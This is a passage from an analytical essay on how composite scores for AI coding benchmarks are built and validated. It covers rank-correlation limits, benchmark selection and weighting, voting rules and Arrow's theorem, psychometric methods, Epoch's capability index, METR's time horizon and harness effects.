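| 0.65C + 0.35P only, plain average | 60 | 0.929 | 28 places |
| C only, plain average | 66 | 0.806 | 46 places |

The last row leaves out process, safety and efficiency, and also drops the difficulty and dimension weights. The third row drops only those weights, and one model still moves 24 places. A good part of the disagreement with plain correctness may therefore come from how the benchmark averages tasks, which readers are less likely to notice than the formula for scoring a trial. The safety factor hardly affects the ranking, since agents passed 99.5% of the safety checks on average.

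### What a rank correlation leaves out

A correlation of 0.964 sounds like near-perfect agreement, yet one model moved 14 places. Spearman's rank correlation, which Xiao uses, is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is each model's change in rank. If one of 39 models falls 14 places and the others keep their order, 14 models each rise by one place. Then Σd² is 14² + 14 = 210, and the correlation is still 0.979. If only the first and second models swap places, it is 0.9998. So the statistic is almost blind to a change of winner and to a big fall by a single model, which are the two things that buyers and developers care about most.

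If two rankings of 66 models have a Spearman correlation of 0.806, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a model's rank is about 12 places. A designer can report this figure along with the largest change in rank and the number of models that leave the top ten.

A harder test of ClawProBench's ranking used a separate set of 68 tasks, which Xiao fixed in advance so that later changes to the benchmark wouldn't affect them. Across 29 models, the ranking on these tasks had a correlation of only 0.175 with the main ranking (95% interval −0.23 to 0.54). That interval is compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one, so we can't tell from these data how well one ranking predicts the other. Among the 27 models with positive scores on both sets, the leader on the main set came 22nd on the other.

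One likely reason is that the scores are close together. The top 15 entries on the 68 tasks span 0.075 points, while switching the harness changed one model's score by 0.072. The harness is therefore also worth varying, even though that requires new runs.

### Which benchmarks to include

When the components are whole benchmarks, the designer also has to decide which ones to include. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined this for the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six general benchmarks for 4,576 models. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of several values of α. The leader under equal weights lost first place in 12% of draws when α was 10, 38% when α was 1, and 63% when α was 0.1. When α was 1, 23 different models led at least once. The equal-weights leader ranked only 441st on MATH, the mathematics component.

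Changing the list of benchmarks also had large effects. When MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, was dropped from the six benchmarks, the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved more than 100 places, even though MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the reasoning test BBH, which stayed in. Sha and Zhao also tried every set of four benchmarks and compared each resulting ranking with the full one using Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models keep their order. The best set scored 0.943 and the worst 0.764. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the weights.

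Dropping a benchmark gives it a weight of zero, so this conclusion partly reflects how extreme that change is. It is still useful, because designers who argue over whether a component deserves 20% or 25% often choose the components with much less discussion.

Near-duplicate benchmarks deserve particular attention because they give extra weight to whatever they measure. Adding four close copies of one benchmark to a composite of ten, all equally weighted, raises the combined share of that benchmark and its copies from 10% to 36%. Designers of coding composites can do this by accident when they count each programming language separately. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, scores on simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript had correlations of up to 0.84. Sha and Zhao found that the leaderboard's 20 categories formed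 about seven groups.

The designer can drop the duplicates or keep them and reduce their weights. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, prefer to keep them. They compare the written descriptions of the benchmarks and give each one the weight

u_i = 1 / Σ_j k(d_ij)

where d_ij is the distance between descriptions i and j, and k falls from 1 for identical descriptions towards 0 for very different ones. The sum includes the benchmark itself. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and five identical ones get 1/5 each, so together they count once.

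Lin and Lin tested their method on 148 benchmarks, using scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. They added four exact copies of one benchmark at a time and measured how far models moved in the ranking. Under simple averaging, models moved an average of 5.9 places. Adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty before applying equal weights reduced the average to 1.9 places. Lin and Lin's own weights reduced it to 0.6, though the largest single move was still 44 places.

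This makes the ranking steadier, but not clearly more accurate. The new weights predicted results on held-out benchmarks about as well as equal weights did. Replacing a suite of ten benchmarks with the full pool did help, raising the average rank correlation with held-out benchmarks from 0.804 to 0.839 for the models with the most complete results. Closely related benchmarks can therefore be worth keeping, because a new set of similar tasks reduces random error even if it adds no new topic, whereas an exact copy does not.

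### Missing scores

Lin and Lin's collection contained only 10.3% of the possible scores. Averaging only the available scores can be very misleading. Suppose one model scores 96 on an easy benchmark and 50 on a hard one, while another scores 95 on the easy benchmark and doesn't report the hard one. Their averages are 73 and 95. Comparing the two only on benchmarks they share avoids this problem, as does fitting a difficulty for each benchmark.

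Missing scores can also interfere with the correction for duplicates. If a benchmark is listed five times and each copy has a weight of 1/5, a model that reports all five gets the benchmark's full weight, but a model that reports only one gets a fifth of it. When each copy had scores for only a quarter of the models scored on the original, adding the copies moved models by an average of 0.76 places under Lin and Lin's weights, more than the 0.68 under equal weights. They cut the average move to 0.15 by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it reported.

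None of these methods can recover results that developers left out because they were bad. The safest remedy is for leaderboard operators to test every model on every component themselves.

### Using only the order

Some designers avoid the problems of scale by treating each component, or each task, as a voter that ranks the models. The points system in Fishburn's example, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and so on, is a Borda count. The mean win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins, averaged over tasks, and it gives the same order as a Borda count when there are no ties. HELM, a broad suite for language models, and a code-generation leaderboard from the BigCode project have used the mean win rate. Pairwise majority, Condorcet's rule, puts A above B if more components rank A higher.

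Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show how another model can change a mean win rate. Three models, here A, B and C, compete on nine tasks, and then D joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie, with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons. Afterwards B leads with 19 wins in 27 comparisons to A's 16, although A still beats B on six of the nine tasks. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, apparently by mistake.) Adding D helps B because D loses to B every time but sometimes beats A. A developer could exploit this by entering weaker versions of its own model.

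Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that its ordering of two models depends only on how those two compare, regardless of which other models are on the leaderboard. But pairwise majority may not produce a ranking. In the table, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so the majorities form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer voting rule can avoid such problems entirely. Suppose at least two components rank at least three models, and a rule has to turn every possible combination of those rankings into one consistent ranking. No such rule meets all three of these conditions:

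- If every component puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the components order A and B.
- No single component always decides the result.

The mean win rate violates the condition about A and B. Pairwise majority meets all three conditions but sometimes fails to give a consistent ranking. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum on fixed scales, because the sum uses the sizes of the differences as well as the order. Its designer therefore has to justify the exchange rates.

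How often these failures occur depends on the number of voters. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied older models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, treating metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length as voters. Searching through sets of models and metrics, they found majority cycles in 51 subjects, and 44 subjects in which adding a model reversed the order of two others under average ranks. In one case, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth.

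*Better than Average* (2021), on the other hand, searched for similar reversals under the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from pairwise comparisons. It treated individual test items as voters and found no reversals with more than ten items. A coding composite with three or four components is closer to the first situation.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured this kind of instability on real benchmarks. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they looked for the way of randomising part of each task's answer key that would change the overall ranking most. Randomising answers moves every model's expected score towards chance but keeps the models in the same order on that task. If a fraction a of the answers stays intact, a score s becomes a × s plus a constant that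 is the same for every model, so a acts as that task's weight in the average. They were therefore searching for the task weights that change the ranking most.

The ranking could change more when the benchmark was more diverse, with a correlation of 0.96. In the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had very diverse tasks, the search could move one of 100 models by about 85 places. This is a worst case, since the search could reduce a task to around 1% of its original influence. Even when every task kept at least half its influence, one model could still move about 45 places. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models instead and found a lower correlation of 0.61. The software package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) calculates both measures.

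This fits Wilks's result about correlated components, but a designer shouldn't seek stability by keeping only components that correlate. If a buyer cares about qualities that trade off against each other, some instability in the ranking accurately reflects that tradeoff.

### Conditions that escape Arrow

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real components don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues test three patterns under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking. (The first two also require an odd number of components.)

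- Single-peaked: the models can stand in a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each component has one favorite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
- Group-separable: in any set of three or more models, there is a group that every component puts entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- Nearly unanimous: any two components disagree about at most one pair of models.

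They checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held on all 57 subjects. These patterns are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking. Majority voting gave one in 93.65% of the individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but only in 80.84% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A composite of correctness, speed and readability is more like the mix of accuracy and efficiency. Most of these tests used only a few models at a time, and the patterns became rarer as the sets grew, so we should expect more cycles on a leaderboard with 40 agents.

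When there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from the machine-learning repository OpenML, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist shorter than the full list.

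Voting rules have their own drawbacks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies eight of them to benchmarks, and most can produce ties or several winners. Rules based on order also ignore the size of every lead, so pairwise majority would put O4-Mini-High above Gemini on COMPASS even if its code quality were 40 points worse. I would use these rules when the component scores are only ordinal, or as an alternative in a sensitivity analysis.

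### Publishing a profile without a total

A designer whose ranking changes with every reasonable choice can publish the component scores and leave out the total. There is a mathematical argument for doing so when the components are unrelated. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at ρ, no positive weighting of them can correlate above

√((1 + ρ)/2)

with both. Efficiency and quality in COMPASS correlate at 0.022 across individual solutions, so the limit is 0.71. Even the best compromise would share only about half its variance with each of the two components.

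The main disadvantage of a profile is that it leaves many pairs of models unranked. With k unrelated components and no ties, the chance that one model beats the other on all of them is 2/2^k, which is 25% for three components and 3% for six. Real components are usually positively correlated, which raises these chances. When a pair is unranked, some readers will average the columns, which weights the components equally without any justification for doing so.

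Designers can reduce this problem by publishing the orders that hold throughout a stated range of weights, and putting models in the same tier when their order depends on the weights chosen within that range. For COMPASS, this fully ranks O4-Mini-High, Gemini and Claude Opus 4 if no weight exceeds 2/5. If the weights can range from 1/6 to 1/2, O4-Mini-High and Gemini share the top tier, and a buyer who cares mostly about fast code can choose between them on efficiency alone.

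## Compare the score with a psychological test: what carries over to AI models

Designers of coding composites mostly choose their weights by hand. Psychologists who build mental tests give them to hundreds or thousands of people, then use the pattern of results to check whether the questions measure the same thing and to help decide how much each should count. Researchers have begun to do the same with AI models. Two well-known measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, come from curves fitted to results instead of a published list of weights.

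### How test results can set the weights

Factor analysis extends the reflective model to several constructs at once. It treats each score x_i as a weighted sum of unobserved factors f, plus an error:

x_i = λ_i1 f_1 + λ_i2 f_2 + … + ε_i

In an exploratory analysis, the software estimates every loading λ and the researcher names the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance, for example by assuming that a coding test doesn't depend on the general knowledge factor. If the model then can't reproduce the observed correlations, that is evidence against the theory behind it.

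Psychologists check whether tests of the same construct correlate with each other (convergent validity), and whether they correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Suppose two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.90 across many models, but both also correlate at 0.89 with a history quiz. The benchmarks would then measure some trait on which the models differ, but we would have little reason to call it coding ability.

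Item response theory works with single questions or tasks, which psychologists call items. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of solving it is 50%, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises around b. If a task has b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, an agent with an ability of 1 solves it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.75)), or 68%, and an agent with an ability of 0 solves it 32% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add a third parameter for lucky guesses.

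The fitted discriminations then serve as the weights. If every agent attempts the same tasks, the only feature of an agent's results that affects its estimated ability θ is the sum of the discriminations of the tasks it solved. Suppose five tasks have discriminations of 2.5, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. An agent that solves only the first two gets 4.5 and one that solves only the last three gets 2.5, so the first has the higher estimated ability despite solving fewer tasks. Difficulty doesn't enter this sum, so an agent gets no extra credit for solving hard tasks while failing easy ones. If all the discriminations are equal, as in the Rasch model, the sum reduces to a count of solved tasks.

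### The general factor in AI models' scores

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns reviews the first factor analyses of language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) used tasks from the HELM suite and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. They had more tasks than models, and the fit was poor by the usual standards. Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates. They tried grouping the tasks by a theory of human abilities, but this didn't fit the data. They ended up with one general factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

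Two analyses from 2026 also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used a small set of benchmarks, including HumanEval.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | 33% of shared variance |
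| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tasks | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns, plain factor model | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because "shared variance" includes only what the factors explain, while the 90% comes from a principal components analysis, which has no separate error term. But a large general factor is clearly the usual result, and it makes discriminant validity hard to show. In the study of 156 models, every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so any two should correlate at 0.58 or more, whatever their subjects.

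*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports one exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Writing code could be nearly independent of general knowledge, or the low figure could come from a small sample, since the study accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

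Kearns suspected that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters. The 19 tasks in that analysis come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles in language and logic, so none required writing a program. The plain factor model did not include the models' sizes, but the logarithm of size explained 47% of the variance in its dominant factor. Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities that, together with error, produce the scores. It also converts each score to log-odds after allowing for guessing. Its three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concluded that the single general factor was an illusion created by size.

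The results support a weaker conclusion. When Kearns used the log-odds but left out size, the three main factors had almost the same shares as with size included: 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of scale broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still have a good deal in common. Parameter counts also don't measure the amount or quality of a model's training data, and either could account for some of the remaining correlation.

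Including size improved the fit by two criteria that penalise complicated models, but it is less clear that it improves prediction. On tasks left out of the fit, the model that includes size had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for a principal-components approach. The difference was far from statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. I would treat size as one known cause of the general factor and leave open how many others there are. This check isn't possible for many commercial AI models because their developers don't publish parameter counts.

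### Item response models on coding benchmarks

Several 2026 papers apply item response theory to coding agents, including *Agent psychometrics* and *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*. The most useful one for somebody building a score is *Model or Scaffold?* by Bulut, a measurement researcher. It treats 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified as test-takers and the benchmark's 500 tasks as items.

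The two-parameter model fitted the results better than the Rasch model, so the tasks differ in discrimination. But the ability estimates from the two models correlated at 0.995, so weighting tasks by their discrimination gave almost the same ranking as counting solved tasks. This is what we would expect from Wilks's result that the choice of weights matters little when a score combines many positively correlated components.

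The method is more useful when agents haven't all attempted the same tasks. In an adaptive test, the software picks each new task to be close in difficulty to the current estimate of the agent's ability, since a task the agent will almost certainly pass or fail gives little information. After 25 tasks chosen this way, Bulut could predict a run's pass rate on all 500 tasks with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 points for the raw pass rate on 25 random tasks.

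The same technique is suitable for combining many tasks into one correctness score, but people still have to decide how much weight correctness gets relative to readability. If a designer used the technique on a whole composite, with correctness, speed and readability as the items, the software would return weights. Like the weights from principal components, these would reflect only how well each component agrees with the others.

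### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats each benchmark as a single test item. Its index, the ECI, grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues set out to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks, such as GPT-2 and GPT-5. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. The method still works if enough benchmarks have models in common, much as a chess rating can compare players who have never played each other.

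The current version, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%, and α_b is the slope, which corresponds to discrimination. The software estimates all of these together. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would not change any prediction, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

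In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal". We can estimate how much from the formula and the noise it assumes. A benchmark's pull on a model's ECI is roughly proportional to

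(α_b / σ_b)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the model's expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 145. For a model at 165, which should score 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML, WeirdML counts slightly more. No single list of weights could do this, and it is a sensible way to handle benchmarks that become too easy.

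Several assumptions replace the weights. One is that a single number can describe each model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case" but worth trying for its simplicity. Others are that the curve has this particular shape and that each benchmark is equally difficult for all models of the same capability. Each score also counts as separate evidence, so five similar coding benchmarks would pull the index towards coding. Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks, though it doesn't set their difficulties by hand.

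The shape of the curve also determines the distances on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI progress, compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine such intervals. This is mathematically correct, because someone could stretch the top of the scale and bend the curves to match without changing any predicted score. The models would stay in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between them would change.

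Some convergent evidence supports the ECI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the ECI and an index built from different benchmarks. But newer models do better on nearly everything, so any two measures of progress will correlate highly over a few years of releases. A harder test would compare models released in the same few months.

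Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate version of the index for coding. This version keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its software-engineering benchmarks alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a software-engineering ECI of 160 codes about as well as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These values can't show whether AI is improving faster at coding than at mathematics, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in the domain to get a score, which is thin coverage for a construct as broad as software engineering.

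### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gets its difficulties from people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI agent completes half the time. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

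Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a task that takes people 30 minutes and a 20% chance on one that takes them 8 hours. This is an item response curve with the difficulty fixed in advance at ln t and a slope, β, that varies by agent instead of by task.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time for each task, or experts' estimates when it has no reliable times. The tasks mainly concern software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each agent attempts every task six times.

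Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, and adding a new AI model doesn't change how long a task takes a person. But the scale assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI agents, which is only roughly true. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks of similar length. Someone who knew the kind of task could often predict the result much better than the horizon does.

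The human times are also uncertain, although the fit treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. An error that grows with task length would affect it, for example if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for that.

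Long horizons are particularly uncertain. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite had few very long tasks, and the model was solving most of the others. By May, METR was warning that the suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

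In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The trend across many models is less noisy than any single estimate. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

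The ECI and the time horizon mostly agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability estimates to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested. The line explained 85% of the variance among the rest. A line fitted the same way to SWE-bench Verified scores was less accurate than guessing the average for every model, though few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a measured horizon.

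### What applies to any test-taker

Much of what psychologists require of a test also applies when the test-takers are AI models. The designer still has to define the construct, because factor analysis doesn't identify what a factor measures. Ilić and Gignac called their general factor "Artificial General Ability", while Kearns thinks the same kind of factor largely reflects model size. We can't tell from the loadings alone which interpretation is right.

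Reliability carries over too, but it depends on whether the tasks or the runs are repeated. Bulut estimates a reliability of 0.99 for the SWE-bench Verified abilities, since every run attempted all 500 tasks. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would therefore give nearly the same ranking of those runs, but a second run wouldn't necessarily get the same score. When Bulut predicted 24 runs from earlier ones with the same model and harness, the 95% intervals contained the result only 58% of the time. Some of those pairs probably differed in version or in the number of attempts allowed, which the labels didn't record.

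Content coverage matters as much for an AI agent as for a pupil. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The hours on its scale therefore refer to fairly tidy work. The agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

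### Test-takers that are few and related

Other parts of the comparison are more doubtful, starting with the sample. A psychologist can test a thousand people chosen to represent a country's adults, but AI models aren't a sample of any population so well defined. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of models changes so fast that factors found one year may not hold the next. Many models are also built from the same earlier model. If 200 models come from 20 families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8, they provide about as much information as 24 unrelated models.

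Methods that estimate how tasks behave need results from many models. Jiang and colleagues warn in a 2026 paper, cited by Bulut, that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. COMPASS tested three models and AIChipBench four, so neither could use these methods.

The estimates also depend on which systems are in the sample. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions. The tasks on which the ten best systems all got the same result had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the tasks that separated them (1.82), because they distinguish very well between a weak agent from 2023 and a strong one from 2025. All ten systems solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks. A designer who kept the tasks with the highest discrimination, as a textbook might advise, could end up with a benchmark that can't rank the leaders.

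Some of these problems have remedies. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicate models before their analysis, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates abilities for families of models, so related models don't have to count as independent cases. Designers can also simulate results from their own fitted model to check whether the analysis recovers the values they put in. Bulut did this with 160 artificial leaderboards and found that the analysis recovered task difficulties well. For discrimination, a designer can refit the curves using only the systems the score is meant to compare, if there are enough of them.

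A score that only summarises how these models did on these tasks doesn't need a population of models. Researchers need one when they generalise to untested models, or give a factor a meaning that is meant to hold for later generations.

### Differences between models and abilities within one

A factor describes how test-takers differ from each other, and we may learn little from it about what happens inside any of them. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, so speed and mistakes are negatively correlated across typists. But almost any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

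The same could be true of coding scores. Models that pass more tests may also write cleaner code, because better training improves both. But a given model may write messier code when its instructions put more pressure on passing the tests. A developer who saw only the correlation across models would expect that pressure to produce cleaner code as well as more passed tests.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes its analogy with psychology as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". On this view, a factor is a compact description of how models' scores vary together, and it need not be a faculty inside the model. This is a fair defence of using factors to summarise or predict scores, but it means dropping the claim that the factor causes the scores, which a leaderboard for "coding ability" usually implies.

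AI researchers can also test the causal claim more directly than psychologists can. They can copy a model, train the copy on Rust alone and see whether its Python and Java scores rise too. Kearns suggests going further and intervening on the internal circuits that seem to produce a capability.

### Tasks that favour some models

A fair item should be equally hard for everyone with the same ability. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. An arithmetic problem about cricket fails this condition if children who know the game do better on it than children who are equally good at arithmetic but don't know the game. The total score then partly measures knowledge of cricket.

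AI benchmarks show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its capability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software engineering held across most generations, but its deficit in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

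Suppose a coding benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.10. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 62%, but if it codes as well as a model with an ECI of 155, it will score 73%. On a single general scale, those 11 extra points count as noise. If Epoch AI added several more coding benchmarks, this model's general ECI would rise even though the model hadn't changed.

The software-engineering ECI partly addresses this by giving coding its own scale, but one company's models could still be much better at some kinds of coding, such as front-end work, than their overall results suggest. Psychologists check for this by comparing how groups with equal total scores do on each item. A benchmark designer can do the same with model families and report which tasks favour which family. If front-end work is part of the construct, those tasks belong in the benchmark, and the designer should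 publish them as a subscore. If a family does better on some tasks because its training data contained the solutions, the designer should remove those tasks.

### A test-taker made of a model and a harness

A person who sits a test is one thing, while a coding agent is a model together with the harness that runs it. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmarks credit the model with results that belong to the whole system. Their main evidence is a set of nine entries on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate ranges from 58.0% in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own harness, to 79.8% in one called ForgeCode. (Gorinova and colleagues work at the company Tessl and have built a harness themselves, but anyone can check the leaderboard.)

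Bulut tried to separate the two statistically by writing an agent's ability as

ability = model + harness + pair

where the last term covers anything peculiar to that combination, including differences between runs. Over all 166 SWE-bench Verified runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and the pair for 9%. These shares mean little, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a model and a harness only ever appear together, no statistical method can tell which deserves the credit. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlap, the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%, though the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has much more overlap, and its shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

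A share of 8% is compatible with a 22-point range for a single model. The model's share is large partly because the leaderboard includes both weak and strong models. On the log-odds scale, the harness and the pair together have a standard deviation of about 0.57 on Terminal-Bench. Nine harnesses with that spread would typically span about 1.7 units, the difference between solving a task 30% and 70% of the time. The choice of harness therefore matters little when comparing a 2026 model with a much older one, but it can easily decide the order of two current leaders.

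*Agent psychometrics* assumes that a model's ability and a harness's ability add up. This is nearly right. Bulut found that the effect of the specific model-harness pair is small, but that the fit is clearly worse without it. In EPAM's harness, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o scored only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. Anyone repeating the analysis should check the data first, because two runs had faulty files that marked most or all tasks as failed. Including them would have made the variance of the pair effect more than five times as large.

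Running every model in the same reference harness makes comparisons between models fairer, and it seems to work reasonably well. Bulut estimated the effects of 25 models without using any runs in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's reference harness, and these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the same models' results in Terminus 2. But a fixed harness may suit some models better than others. METR instead chooses a suitable harness for each agent after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. This comes closer to measuring the model's best performance, but the result then depends on how well METR chooses the harness.

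Gorinova and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to record the versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, and to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. Bulut similarly recommends running each new model in a reference harness and a few strong models in each new harness, so that later analyses can separate the effects of model and harness. A buyer who already knows which harness the team will use can skip that analysis and test the candidate models in that harness.

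## Compare the score with outcomes outside the benchmark

A composite can have sensible components, defensible weights and a stable ranking and still predict nothing about what happens when people use the agents. To check, the designer has to compare the score with a criterion, which is an outcome measured separately from the benchmark. Psychologists call the relationship between the two criterion validity and usually report it as a correlation. For instance, an employer can check a hiring test by comparing scores with the performance of current staff (concurrent validity) or with the performance of new staff a year later (predictive validity). Berndt and colleagues list predictive relationships among the evidence that would support interpreting a pass rate as a measure of broad capability.

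### Which outcome to use

Four outcomes are plausible for code, and each has gaps.

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by maintainers | Fit with the project, readability, whether anyone wants the change | Faults that reviewers overlook |
| Later defects and rework | Whether the code holds up in use | Causes, since many changes interact |
| Time saved | The cost of prompting, checking and repairing | Better quality, and work nobody would have tried without AI |
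| Developers' choice of agent | The whole product, on their own work | Ability apart from price, speed and habit |

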